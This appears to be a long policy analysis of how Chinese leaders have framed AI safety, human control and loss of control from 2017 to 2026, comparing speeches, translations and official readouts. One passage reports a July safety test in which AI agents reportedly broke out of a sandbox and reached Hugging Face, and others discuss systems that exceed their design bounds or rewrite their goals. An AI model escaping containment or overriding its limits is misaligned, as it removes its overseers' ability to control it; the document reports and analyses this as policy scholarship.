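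The Chinese sentence uses the pattern 越是…越要, "the more… the more we must", so Xi is saying that the need for precautions grows with the speed of progress. The official English translation mentions both the speed and the precautions but not that one should increase with the other. It also replaces "promptly" (及时) with "constantly". This drops the requirement to act in time, since a government can constantly refine its safeguards and still be too late.

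This sentence is the strongest evidence that Xi himself worries about loss of control. He tied the danger to the pace of the technology, as many people who fear advanced AI do, although he could have ended on growth or friendship between nations and nearly did. The thousand *li* also recalls the horse, and together the two lines mean that the faster the horse runs, the more care it needs.

The middle demand, to judge the *chidu* (尺度, a measure or yardstick) exactly, may mean regulating less as well as more. Guo's "calibrate" keeps that ambiguity, while "precise and effective" hides it.

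Premier Li Qiang had warned of "losing control" of technology some three weeks before Xi did, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). The wording was therefore probably a position the leadership had agreed on rather than a personal remark, which gives it more authority.

China's state television presented human control as the main news of the speech for viewers at home. The headline of its clip was the demand that AI always stay under human control, and its summary mentions nothing else.

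### What Xi left out

Xi objects to "overstretching" national security directly after demanding human control, in the same observation. The day before, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian had already objected to technological blockades, as reported in Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026).

The Russian state agency RIA Novosti misreported Xi as saying that countries must oppose overstretching *in order to* keep AI under human control. The Chinese has only 同时 ("at the same time") between the two requests, and Xi claimed no link between them.

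But they can conflict. A government that fears loss of control might want to keep the most powerful chips or models away from careless developers abroad, and the countries it shut out would call that overstretching. China's own export proposals of October 2026 are open to the same complaint.

The first observation raises a similar difficulty. In it, Xi encouraged open source, as the government had in 2023. Open models have safety advantages, since researchers anywhere can examine them for dangerous behaviour. But monitoring and emergency response are much harder when thousands of people run copies of a model on their own machines. Xi did not say whether some models should stay closed.

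Xi named no catastrophe, and he did not describe how control might fail or what level of ability would make a system too dangerous to release. Others in China were more specific. For the same conference, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report with "the age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代) in its title. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, and Xi did not use the term.

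In September, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, described an incident from a safety test in July, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*. AI agents made by the American company OpenAI broke out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Zhang said that an agent may break through limits and cause unforeseen damage even if its makers never gave it the permissions to do so. He added that it may do harm without malice, simply to finish its task.

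Xinhua's commentary shows that Xi's words can also be applied to harms other than loss of control. It warns against letting AI escape control and "bite back" (反噬) at human well-being, which is stronger than anything in the speech. But the dangers it then names are biased algorithms, feeds that trap people in one point of view, and misuse of data. As evidence that China keeps AI under human control, it cites the revised Cybersecurity Law and rules on deepfakes and generative AI. A company could comply with most of these rules and still deploy an agent it could not stop.

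Xi may give no technical thresholds because he thinks the details belong to specialists. Heads of state seldom define thresholds in an opening address, and other governments can endorse a general phrase more easily. This explanation is weaker for why he names no catastrophe, since naming a danger takes no technical knowledge.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Guo responded two days later, in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interest.

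Guo was more likely answering a claim about China than dismissing the dangers that Xi had raised in July, though the English reads like a dismissal. In the Chinese reported by the Russian agency Sputnik's Chinese service, he objected to people who spread "threat narratives of all kinds" (各种威胁叙事). Sputnik also reported the journalist's question, which mentioned both the proposed slowdown and a claim that China's advantage in AI could endanger American national security.

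Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

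The next day a journalist asked Guo again about the calls to slow down, and also how China assessed the risks. This time he repeated Xi's closing sentence from Shanghai and said that China took inherent and secondary risks seriously. He pointed out that Chinese authorities had released a third version of their AI safety framework the day before, and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

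Some of the warnings Guo was responding to were about human extinction. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) mentions the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Guo spoke of AI "getting out of control" but, like Xi, did not mention death or extinction.

Guo did not rule out or offer a slowdown in either answer, or name conditions under which China would consider one. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The Guardian that Beijing was certainly not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms. He said it saw AI as a core part of national sovereignty and the appeals for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American lead, according to enikos.gr.

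This objection is strong against Amodei's proposal, because China would stay behind if both countries slowed while Washington withheld chips. It is weaker against slowing in general. If nobody can control a sufficiently advanced system, it matters little whose laboratory builds it first. Beijing could also have proposed a mutual slowdown in return for chips, but Guo proposed only a broader process at the United Nations. That process is likely to take years, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand for prompt measures.

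Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a consultancy in Beijing, saw more agreement than the exchange suggested. He noted that the new framework covers autonomous agents and hypothetical systems that improve their own abilities. In the same week, Trump called fears of extinction a scam. The Chinese government's public position on the danger was therefore closer to Amodei's than Trump's was.

### Gao Wen's narrower limit

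Amodei and Altman published further essays on November 30. Chinese specialists answered them that week at a Hong Kong forum organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

The clearest answer came from Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he said, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The headline overstates his rank, since he only advises the state. In a longer version on the Russian site SIA, he says that China should not restrict AI's development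 merely because of one concern or another, and that regulators should focus on making systems reliable and trustworthy.

Gao did accept one kind of limit, saying that restrictions should fall on systems that could go beyond the bounds of their design or rewrite their own goals. This is more specific than anything Xi said in Shanghai, because it identifies which systems would justify holding back. But its scope depends heavily on what counts as going beyond those bounds. The agents that left their sandbox in July did so in one sense, so a broad reading would cover some of the most advanced systems already in use. If a system must also choose new goals for itself, the rule might cover none of them. The reports do not include any clarification from Gao.

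Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who chaired the session, warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when one will cross its limits. A rule that applies only to systems able to cross their limits would therefore require testing for that ability before release. Some systems would have to wait for the results, which would delay them even if officials did not call it a slowdown.

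Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. According to The Free Press Journal, the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with it, and Amodei's latest essay proposed a speed limit on it. A system that redesigns its successor comes close to Gao's second category, so Amodei and Gao may disagree more about whether to slow everything else than about which systems to restrict.

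Gong Ke, who directs an institute on China's AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict rules coexist with innovation, and wanted developers to be required to report incidents. The comparison supports more caution than he drew from it, because aviation regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, regardless of market demand.

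### What firmer wording would look like

A Chinese leader would go further than Xi did in Shanghai by saying that developers must not release a system that can evade shutdown, even if the tests delay China's progress. Such a statement would identify a specific failure, give developers a duty, and set a threshold, though engineers would still have to define "evade". Accepting the delay would be the most revealing part. Xi and his spokesmen have always presented speed and safety as compatible, so an admission that the two can conflict would show which one they would give up.

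A reference to mass death or human extinction would show that the leadership sees loss of control as a possible catastrophe and not just a serious fault, but it would not commit anyone to act.

Xi has repeated his demand for human control of AI to American presidents, which shows persistence but does not bind Chinese developers. A Central Committee decision that included this demand would carry more weight, even if it were worded as generally as the Shanghai speech.

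The commerce ministry's export proposals, which cite the risk of losing control of AI and set a computing threshold, have come closest so far. But a Chinese company could still train and run a model above that threshold in China without showing that anyone can stop it.

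## What the premier and vice premiers say

Two other Standing Committee members spoke about human control of AI in the months before Xi's Shanghai speech. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang raised it at a domestic conference in April 2026, and in June Premier Li Qiang warned about losing control of AI. Their wording matters because they run the government bodies that have to act on what Xi says.

### Li Qiang in Shanghai, 2024 and 2025

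Li opened the World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025, before Xi did so in 2026. In July 2024, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), he began with Xi's letter to the first conference and repeated most of the problems it listed. He then suggested that countries innovate together, share the benefits widely and cooperate on governance. The first suggestion included free trade in equipment, which American chip controls obstruct. He raised safety in the third, using the standard phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable". The ministry's summary does not report him naming any way AI might escape control.

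A year later Li was more open about the difficulty of balancing development and security. He said AI's risks had caused widespread concern and that people urgently needed more consensus on how to strike that balance, according to CTILS's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*. Li came closer than Xi to admitting that the two goals can conflict, though he did not say which should take priority. He also said that people should control the technology however it changed.

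Li's other complaints were about access. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports his warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Donald Trump had announced plans to cut AI regulation a few days before the speech. Li also listed a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent as obstacles. These were probably the most appealing parts of the speech for developing countries that cannot buy chips.

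### A world organisation for AI

On July 26, 2025, the day of the speech, the conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which states that AI "brings unprecedented risks and challenges". Xi had used that phrase at a domestic study session in April, three months before it appeared in this diplomatic text.

Safety is the tenth of the plan's 13 headings. The plan calls for timely risk assessment and "targeted prevention and response measures", as quoted in *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This is more practical than anything Li said in his speech. But the plan only makes recommendations to governments and companies, and no country has to follow it.

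Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Reuters' *China's Premier Li Proposes Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2025) reports that he called on countries to coordinate on both the development and the security of AI. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents the organization as a way to make AI development and governance "open, inclusive and equitable".

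Governments founded the organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. The Nation reports that 29 countries had joined before that month's conference opened, and that China sees the body as a way to give developing countries more influence over AI governance. At Tsinghua in October, Ding listed common security among the organisation's aims, so safety is part of its remit, but only in general terms. None of these descriptions includes the power to test models, inspect laboratories or require companies to report accidents. A body that starts with training, computing power and open models may attract members who would ignore one devoted to rare disasters, and it could add safety work later. But rules for the most capable systems depend on the countries whose companies build them, chiefly the United States and China, and a majority made up of countries that mostly import AI cannot make either of them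 slow down or open its laboratories.

### Li's warnings in 2026

On June 24, 2026, Premier Li Qiang told the "Summer Davos" in Dalian, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in China, that technology had never advanced so fast. He warned that "the risks of losing control and ethical lapses are also mounting" and that the fallout could be severe if governance did not keep up (Li, *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council*, 2026). Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026) translated the first of these risks as "technological runaway", which sounds more like technology that nobody can stop.

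Li was trying to persuade executives to invest in China, so he had little to gain from alarming them, which makes his warning more credible. But he also used it to argue for cooperation. He went on to say that technological walls and blockades were spreading, and concluded from both trends that countries had to work together more. A listener could take the danger of losing control as a reason to lift export controls, though it could equally justify tightening them.

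Earlier in the speech, Li celebrated the "explosive growth" of China's AI sector and said that people had downloaded its large open-source models more than 10 billion times. He offered this as proof that Chinese technology was an opportunity for the world, not a threat. Like Xi, he did not say whether some models should stay closed.

Li went further on November 3 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. In the official English text, *Keynote Speech by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (Li, 2026), he said the internet stood at a crossroads between technological supremacy and a people-centred approach. He described fears that "humans will be controlled by machines" and called keeping technology under human control an urgent new challenge. He said people had to remain in charge (人的主导性) and machines had to remain trustworthy tools, however human-like AI became.

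Xi had called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" in July, and Li used the same Chinese phrase, 可信工具. Li ended his speech with four proposals in the same order as Xi's: open innovation, safety, inclusion and global rules. Under safety, according to the full Chinese text, Li called for cooperation to prevent technology from getting out of control and being abused (防止技术失控滥用). He then objected to overstretching national security, as Xi had.

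But Li added reins to Xi's image of the horse, saying that the more innovation accelerates, the more tightly people must grip the "reins of safety" (安全缰绳). His sentence has the same structure as Xi's closing one in Shanghai, but Li asked for a firmer grip, whereas Xi had asked for exactly measured regulation.

He described a broader problem than what engineers mean by loss of control. Under "humans and machines" he covered machines replacing workers, people coming to resemble machines, and the survival of whatever makes us human. As a remedy, he proposed that machines should help people find better jobs and develop themselves. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of replacement, but it doesn't address the problem of an AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop.

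In the same speech, Li said the internet was beginning to acquire the ability to learn, decide, act and evolve by itself, and that this would bring "powerful energy and momentum" to civilisation. He welcomed this development without connecting it to human control either. Systems that evolve by themselves may be close to those that the state adviser Gao Wen was willing to restrict four weeks later.

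Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Wuzhen speech is much shorter than the speech. It keeps the demand that people remain in charge, the description of AI as a trusted tool and a call for "more controllable" innovation. It leaves out the reins metaphor, the fear of machines controlling people and the phrase about preventing loss of control. The most likely reason is length, since Xinhua also released the full text, which a Zhejiang news site published the next morning. But an official who read only the readout would have missed Li's strongest warnings.

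### Ding Xuexiang, brakes and self-reliance

Ding spoke at the same Wuzhen conference in November 2024. Dong and Wang (2024) report that he made four proposals, on global governance, joint innovation, fairness and, last, cybersecurity. He named a widening digital divide and a more serious cybersecurity situation as the problems. He listed AI alongside other technologies such as big data and blockchain.

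His best-known remark on AI came two months later in Davos, Switzerland, after a World Economic Forum speech that was mainly about trade and globalisation. Answering a question about the speech's themes was not where the remark is recorded as starting; he turned to AI safety while answering a question afterwards. In the English translation that newspapers carried, he said that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence if the braking system is not under control. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries over AI would be a "grey rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people fail to act on.

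Ding's comparison of AI safety to a car's brakes can support either side of the argument about speed. It supports caution because a car needs brakes before anyone drives it, and because brakes can stop the car altogether, which Xi's image of a steady gallop does not suggest. But Ding wanted brakes because they let the driver accelerate. He did not say who should apply them or what should prompt their use. His warning about competition was more pointed, because a country in a race has a reason to skip safety checks even when it knows the danger. He wanted the United Nations to lead the work on common rules.

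Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 as Xi's special representative. He offered to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the results of AI. China signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Zhang's words stayed close to Xi's 2023 governance initiative, so his appearance is mostly evidence of China's diplomatic position.

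Ding made his clearest domestic statement on April 29, 2026, at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) summarises five points. Ding began with self-reliance, saying China's AI sector had to "forge its own path" to withstand outside pressure and attempts to suppress it. He then called for wider application, a closer-knit industry and international cooperation. Finally, he said AI must stay safe and controllable, with stronger regulation so that it always serves humanity and remains under human control.

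Chinese leaders have demanded human control when addressing domestic as well as foreign audiences. A Standing Committee member made the demand, and tied it to regulation, when he spoke to Chinese officials and companies eleven weeks before Xi spoke in Shanghai. But he put it last, and Xinhua did not include it in its headline message.

### What Li tells the ministries

Li's annual government work reports, which set tasks for the whole administration, treat AI mainly as an industry. In the AI passage of the March 2025 report, he promised support for large models, AI phones and computers, robots and smart cars, but did not mention any risk. A year later, in *Report on the Work of the Government*, Li (2026) added a promise of measures on jobs.

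The State Council took up AI again on October 16, 2026, when Li chaired a meeting to review progress on AI Plus. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the ministers called AI a "key variable" for the future and wanted practical use to drive innovation. They asked officials to strengthen research on algorithms, coordinate computing with electricity supply, provide more high-quality data and turn AI into real productive capacity. They then turned to risk, asking officials to coordinate development and security, set measures by industry and by level and type of risk, assess risks more closely and hold the "bottom line" of AI safety (守牢人工智能安全底线).

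The Singapore newspaper put the bottom line in its headline, reversing the meeting's order. A bottom line is a limit that officials may not cross, which sounds firmer than a balance, but the ministers did not say where it lies. Differentiating by industry lets a regulator demand more of a power station than of an advertising agency. But if no ministry writes down what its industry may not do, each will be able to conclude that it has respected the limit.

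### Comparison with Xi

| Speaker and occasion | Where safety comes | Wording on control | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shanghai, July 2024 | Last of three suggestions | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" | Foreign |
| Ding, Davos, January 2025 | A condition for going fast | Brakes under control | Foreign |
| Li, Shanghai, July 2025 | To be balanced with development | People should control AI | Foreign |
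| Ding, Fuzhou, April 2026 | Last of five points | Under human control | Domestic |
| Li, Dalian, June 2026 | After growth and innovation | Names loss of control | Foreign |
| Xi, Shanghai, July 2026 | Second of four proposals | Names loss of control | Foreign |
| State Council, October 2026 | After technology and application | A safety "bottom line" | Domestic |
| Li, Wuzhen, November 2026 | Second of four proposals | Names loss of control | Foreign |

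The premier and vice premiers almost always put development first. The clearest change is in their speeches to foreign audiences, where safety moved from last place in 2024 to second in 2026 and loss of control began to be mentioned explicitly. The two domestic texts put safety at the end, and neither mentions loss of control explicitly. Two texts are too few to show a pattern, and safety would probably have come late in both anyway because they were about expanding AI.

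### Is there disagreement?

Li, Ding and Xi emphasize different things mostly because they have different jobs, so the differences are poor evidence of a dispute. Ding oversees science, so he stresses self-reliance. Li spoke to foreign investors in Dalian about open innovation, but he also told them that China had raised research spending to become more self-reliant.

A leader who really disagreed with Xi might keep using his own ranking of speed and safety after Xi had settled on another, or repeatedly leave out a phrase of Xi's on occasions that called for it. Stronger evidence would be if ministries under Li received orders that contradicted Xi's instructions, or if Li said publicly that China should accept slower progress for the sake of safety and his colleagues then dropped the idea.

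Li and his ministers do not appear to be resisting Xi's language about loss of control. The best candidate for resistance is the State Council meeting of October 2026, where the ministers did not adopt that language three months after Xi had used it. But the commerce ministry, which answers to Li, used the phrase that same day to justify its export proposals, and Li used it himself in Wuzhen 18 days later.

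Phrases also passed between Li and Xi in both directions. Li spoke of losing control before Xi did, and in Wuzhen he warned of "unprecedented security risks", close to the wording Xi had introduced in 2025. The same officials probably prepare or clear both leaders' speeches, so Li's use of "reins" is more likely an approved variation than a personal protest. A private dispute is still possible, and outsiders might recognise it only afterwards, as with the apparent resistance to Xi's formula on development and security.

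## How the weight given to AI risk has changed since 2017

China's leaders gave safety more weight in their speeches to foreign audiences, but their instructions to Chinese officials changed less evenly. By January 2019, the State Council and Xi had already asked for most of the safeguards that Xi asks for today. The leadership said more about risk after ChatGPT appeared, most of all at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The Central Committee then included only part of what Xi said there in its recommendations for the next five-year plan.

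The evidence is nine domestic texts from the top of the system, from the 2017 AI plan to the plenum of October 2026.

### What officials had to do in 2017

The State Council opened its AI plan of July 2017 with six points on China's situation. Four were about opportunity: a new stage in the technology, a new focus of international competition, a new engine for the economy and better public services. The fifth was about the risk that AI might change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and strain the norms of international relations. Officials were to develop AI vigorously while minimizing these risks, so that its development would be "safe, reliable and controllable".

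The State Council's 2017 AI plan put its detailed proposals for managing risk near the end, among the supporting measures. The State Council wanted monitoring and early warning, emergency plans, tests of AI systems, and supervision from the design of an algorithm to its use. Designers would be accountable for their designs, and regulators would separately supervise applications. Officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The sentence that asks for early warning also asks for research on AI's effects on national security and state secrets, so *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, probably means security more than safety there.

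The State Council came close to raising loss of control when it called for China to study "robot alienation" (机器人异化) with other countries. It did not explain the phrase in the plan, but in Marxist usage alienation means that something people have made gains power over them. In its research programme, the State Council also asked for mathematical models of general AI and for systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level, but it did not connect these ambitions with its worry about robots.

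The State Council's 2017 AI plan set much firmer targets for industry than for safety. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. If the industry ministry's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025 covers the same companies, China reached the 2030 target five years early. The plan also called for an initial set of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI safety by 2025, but it gave no way to measure progress on safety.

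### The study session of October 2018

Xi brought AI before the Politburo on October 31, 2018, when the state adviser Gao Wen, then a professor at Peking University, lectured on the state of AI and its trends. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) is a full translation of the readout, in which Xi's speech takes up four paragraphs.

Xi began with AI's strategic importance. He compared it to the lead goose of a flock because it pulls other industries along, and said that developing it faster would help China gain the initiative in global competition. He then urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of research and called for core technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". His third paragraph was about using AI in industry to raise productivity and create new sources of growth.

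The last paragraph was mostly about public services and government. Xi wanted AI in schools, hospitals, care for the elderly, smart cities and public security. He then addressed risk in two sentences. He asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also wanted research on legal, ethical and social problems, and laws and ethical principles to deal with them. He ended by telling officials at every level to study the technology.

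Xi did not repeat the plan's calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency planning. This is poor evidence that he gave AI risk less weight, because the plan could include far more detail and remained in force.

### One sentence in 2019 and another in 2023

On January 21, 2019, Xi spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School about preventing major risks. He covered seven fields, with science and technology fourth, after politics, ideology and the economy. Most of the science and technology passage was about weaknesses in China's research system, such as duplicated spending and scattered teams. He ended it by asking officials to speed up work on a monitoring and early-warning system for science and technology security (科技安全预警监测体系) and on legislation covering AI, gene editing, medical diagnosis, self-driving, drones and service robots.

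Xi was thus asking for early warning six years before the 2025 session, in a sentence that named AI first among the technologies needing laws. The list suggests he saw AI as one of several new technologies that the law had not kept up with. Two months before his request, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited babies, which probably made the lack of laws seem urgent.

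The Politburo held its economic meeting on April 28, 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. In the readout's one sentence on AI, it told officials to attach importance to developing "general AI" (通用人工智能), foster an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks (重视防范风险). The Chinese for "general AI" can mean either AGI or general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The timing suggests the second meaning, but the readout doesn't rule out AGI. Kristy Loke, in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, describes the Politburo's message after ChatGPT as a call to balance development with governance. That description gives too much weight to the clause on risk, which is six characters long and names no danger.

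A month later the National Security Commission asked for better security governance of AI, and in July 2024 the Central Committee ordered officials to build a supervision system for AI safety. AI risk, which had been a clause in other documents, was becoming a separate task.

### The study session of April 2025

The Politburo's second session on AI, on April 25, 2025, had a different agenda, which was how to strengthen AI's "development and supervision" (发展和监管). According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, helped found an institute for AI and robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1986, later led the university, and started a competition for self-driving vehicles. Helen Toner pointed out in DigiChina's collection that he specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, which are not the parts of AI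 that are now booming.

Xi's reported speech has six paragraphs in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which sets the Chinese beside an English translation:

1. China's AI strength had leapt forward, but weaknesses remained in theory and core technology.
2. Researchers should concentrate on basic science, advanced chips and foundational software, and use AI to change how science itself works.
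3. Companies should lead the joint work of industry, universities and users, drawing on China's data and its large market.
4. The state should help with tax, procurement, finance and education.
5. AI brought "unprecedented" opportunities and risks, which required laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.
6. China should help developing countries with AI and work towards widely accepted global rules.

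The headline also changed slightly, from Xi's call for the "healthy" development of AI in 2018 to "healthy and orderly" (健康有序) development in 2025. He also asked for AI to develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

Specialists disagreed about how much was new. Scott Singer, also writing for DigiChina, considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that safety usually gets a sentence or two in such high-level documents, so a whole paragraph was unusual. But they found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethics norms and the national emergency plan revised in February 2025, and judged that Xi was amplifying existing policy rather than redirecting it.

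The older texts support Wagner and Zhou. Officials had been instructed since 2017 to arrange monitoring, early warning and emergency plans. Speaking to the Politburo in 2025, Xi listed all three in one sentence about AI and called the risks unprecedented. A ministry that had neglected the 2017 instructions would now find them harder to ignore.

### Counting the words on risk

The two readouts are similar enough to compare by word count. The table counts English words for both years and covers only Xi's reported speech.

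| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in Xi's reported speech | About 1,040 | 533 |
| Words on risk | 75 | 64 |
| Share on risk | 7% | 12% |
| Position | Near the end of the last of four paragraphs | Fifth of six paragraphs |
| "Controllable" (可控) | Yes | Yes |
| Early warning (预警) | No | Yes |
| Emergency response (应急响应) | No | Yes |
| Human control | No | No |
| Loss of control (失控) | No | No |

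In the 2025 Chinese text, the paragraph on risk takes up 96 of 756 characters, or 13%, almost the same share as in the English.

The share of the reported speech given to risk nearly doubled in the 2025 readout because the rest of the speech shrank by half, from about 965 words to 469. The passage on risk also got shorter, but only from 75 words to 64. That the editors cut it less than the rest is some evidence that risk mattered more, though weaker evidence than the rise in share would suggest.

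The result also depends on what counts as risk. For 2025, leaving out the paragraph's opening clause on opportunities and the words "Xi Jinping pointed out" lowers the Chinese share to 10%, while including an earlier clause on improving AI supervision raises it to 14%. For 2018, counting only the sentence that mentions risks, and not the one on laws and ethics, lowers the share to 3%. Under all of these choices, the share is higher in 2025, by between a few and about eleven percentage points.

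The place of risk in Xi's speeches on AI changed less than the share of each speech he gave to it. In both 2018 and 2025, he turned to risk near the end, after research, industry and the uses of AI. He then closed with an instruction to officials in 2018 and with remarks on international cooperation in 2025.

### What the five-year plan kept

The next five-year plan was the natural place to repeat Xi's wording of April 2025 if the leadership had settled on it. The Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the plan in October 2025. Xi told the committee they were the programmatic document (纲领性文件) for economic and social development in 2026–2030.

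The recommendations call for full implementation of AI Plus and for China to seize the high ground in industrial uses of AI. One sentence on governance calls for officials to improve the relevant laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical criteria, the same four items Xi had listed in the same order in April. The sentence omits the rest of his paragraph, including the description of AI's risks as "unprecedented", the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the demand that AI be safe, reliable and controllable. A separate passage on national security lists AI with data, biology, space and other emerging fields in which the state must strengthen its capabilities.

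The drafters had to cover a whole country's policies and may have lacked room. They may also have seen no need to repeat an order for a supervision system that the same committee had given fifteen months earlier. Even so, the committee could have put Xi's strongest language on AI risk into the plan, and it included only the part about rules.

The legislature approved the full plan in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it was the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip exports. In the text that NPC Observer published, the part on digital development has three chapters, which cover the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the use of the technology across the economy, and a "healthy and orderly" environment for development. The last chapter's title borrows wording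 from the 2025 study session, and the chapters follow the familiar order of building, using and then regulating. AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026) reports that the plan also calls for better AI chips and research on new model architectures.

### The two Politburo meetings and the plenum of 2026

The economic meeting of July 30, 2026 is the closest match for the one in April 2023, because the same body met for the same purpose. AI risk was the last of three clauses on AI in 2023, and it was again the last of three in Xinhua's 2026 readout. The wording had changed from "preventing risks" to "governance", which suggests that officials now had institutions to improve. But the subject still got only one clause, more than three years after ChatGPT's release and thirteen days after Xi spoke in Shanghai about loss of control.

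AI does not appear in the Chinese text of the communiqué from the Central Committee's fifth plenum, held in October 2026, as carried by China Youth Net, the Communist Youth League's news site. The omission is weak evidence of the leaders' view of AI, because the plenum was about other matters. 聯合新聞網 pointed out that it turned to Party discipline, the management of officials and corruption, whereas the 2025 plenum had concentrated on the economy and the five-year plan.

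The communiqué includes the formula on development and security twice. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) translates the first instance as "ensuring both development and security", which sounds more like a result than a balancing act. The second introduces the committee's year-end tasks, which include workplace safety, disaster relief, food and drug safety and social stability. AI would have fit there if the leaders regarded it as a routine source of danger like mines or medicines, though such lists are conventional and change slowly.

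### The nine texts together

| Text | Main subject | Where AI risk comes | What officials are to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, July 2017 | AI | Fifth of six opening points; details near the end | Monitor, warn early, prepare for emergencies, test, supervise |
| Study session, October 2018 | AI | Near the end of the last paragraph | Analyse and prevent risks; make laws and ethical rules |
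| Xi on major risks, January 2019 | Risks to the country | End of the passage on science, fourth of seven fields | Monitor and warn early; make laws |
| Politburo, April 2023 | Economy | Last of three clauses on AI | "Attach importance" to preventing risks |
| Study session, April 2025 | AI | Fifth of six paragraphs | Make laws; monitor, warn early, respond to emergencies |
| Central Committee recommendations, October 2025 | All policy | After AI Plus | Improve laws, policies, norms and ethics |
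| Five-year plan, March 2026 | All policy | Last of three chapters on digital development | Create a "healthy and orderly" environment |
| Politburo, July 2026 | Economy | Last of three clauses on AI | Improve the governance system |
| Plenum communiqué, October 2026 | Party discipline | Nowhere | Nothing |

None of the texts from the 2017 plan to the October 2025 recommendations contains a demand that AI stay under human control or a warning about AI that uses the term *shikong* (loss of control). The closest phrase in them is "robot alienation."

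Nine texts over nine years are a very small sample, and they differ in length and subject. The two study sessions are the most comparable pair, but adding or removing one paragraph in either readout would change the result. The readouts are also edited summaries, and the circulating versions can differ. For example, CSIS translated a sentence on China's weaknesses in theory and core technology that is missing from CSET's translation of Xinhua's report.

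Repeated phrases are also hard to interpret. The leadership has asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI for eight years, which may reflect steady concern or just habit, and counting mentions cannot distinguish the two. New wording such as "unprecedented" is more informative, and so is the absence of that word from the recommendations six months later.

### Why the emphasis changed

The simplest explanation is that AI became more capable, which fits 2023 better than 2025. In 2023 the Politburo took up "general AI" within months of ChatGPT's release. DeepSeek's models had impressed the world in the winter before the April 2025 session, but the session's readout does not mention language models. Toner was struck by how closely it matched the Party's earlier messages despite the changes in the technology. Leaders reacting to particular new abilities would probably have named one. Growing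 capability is again a plausible explanation for the warnings of 2026, although Li Qiang spoke of losing control in June, before the July incident in which AI agents escaped their test environment.

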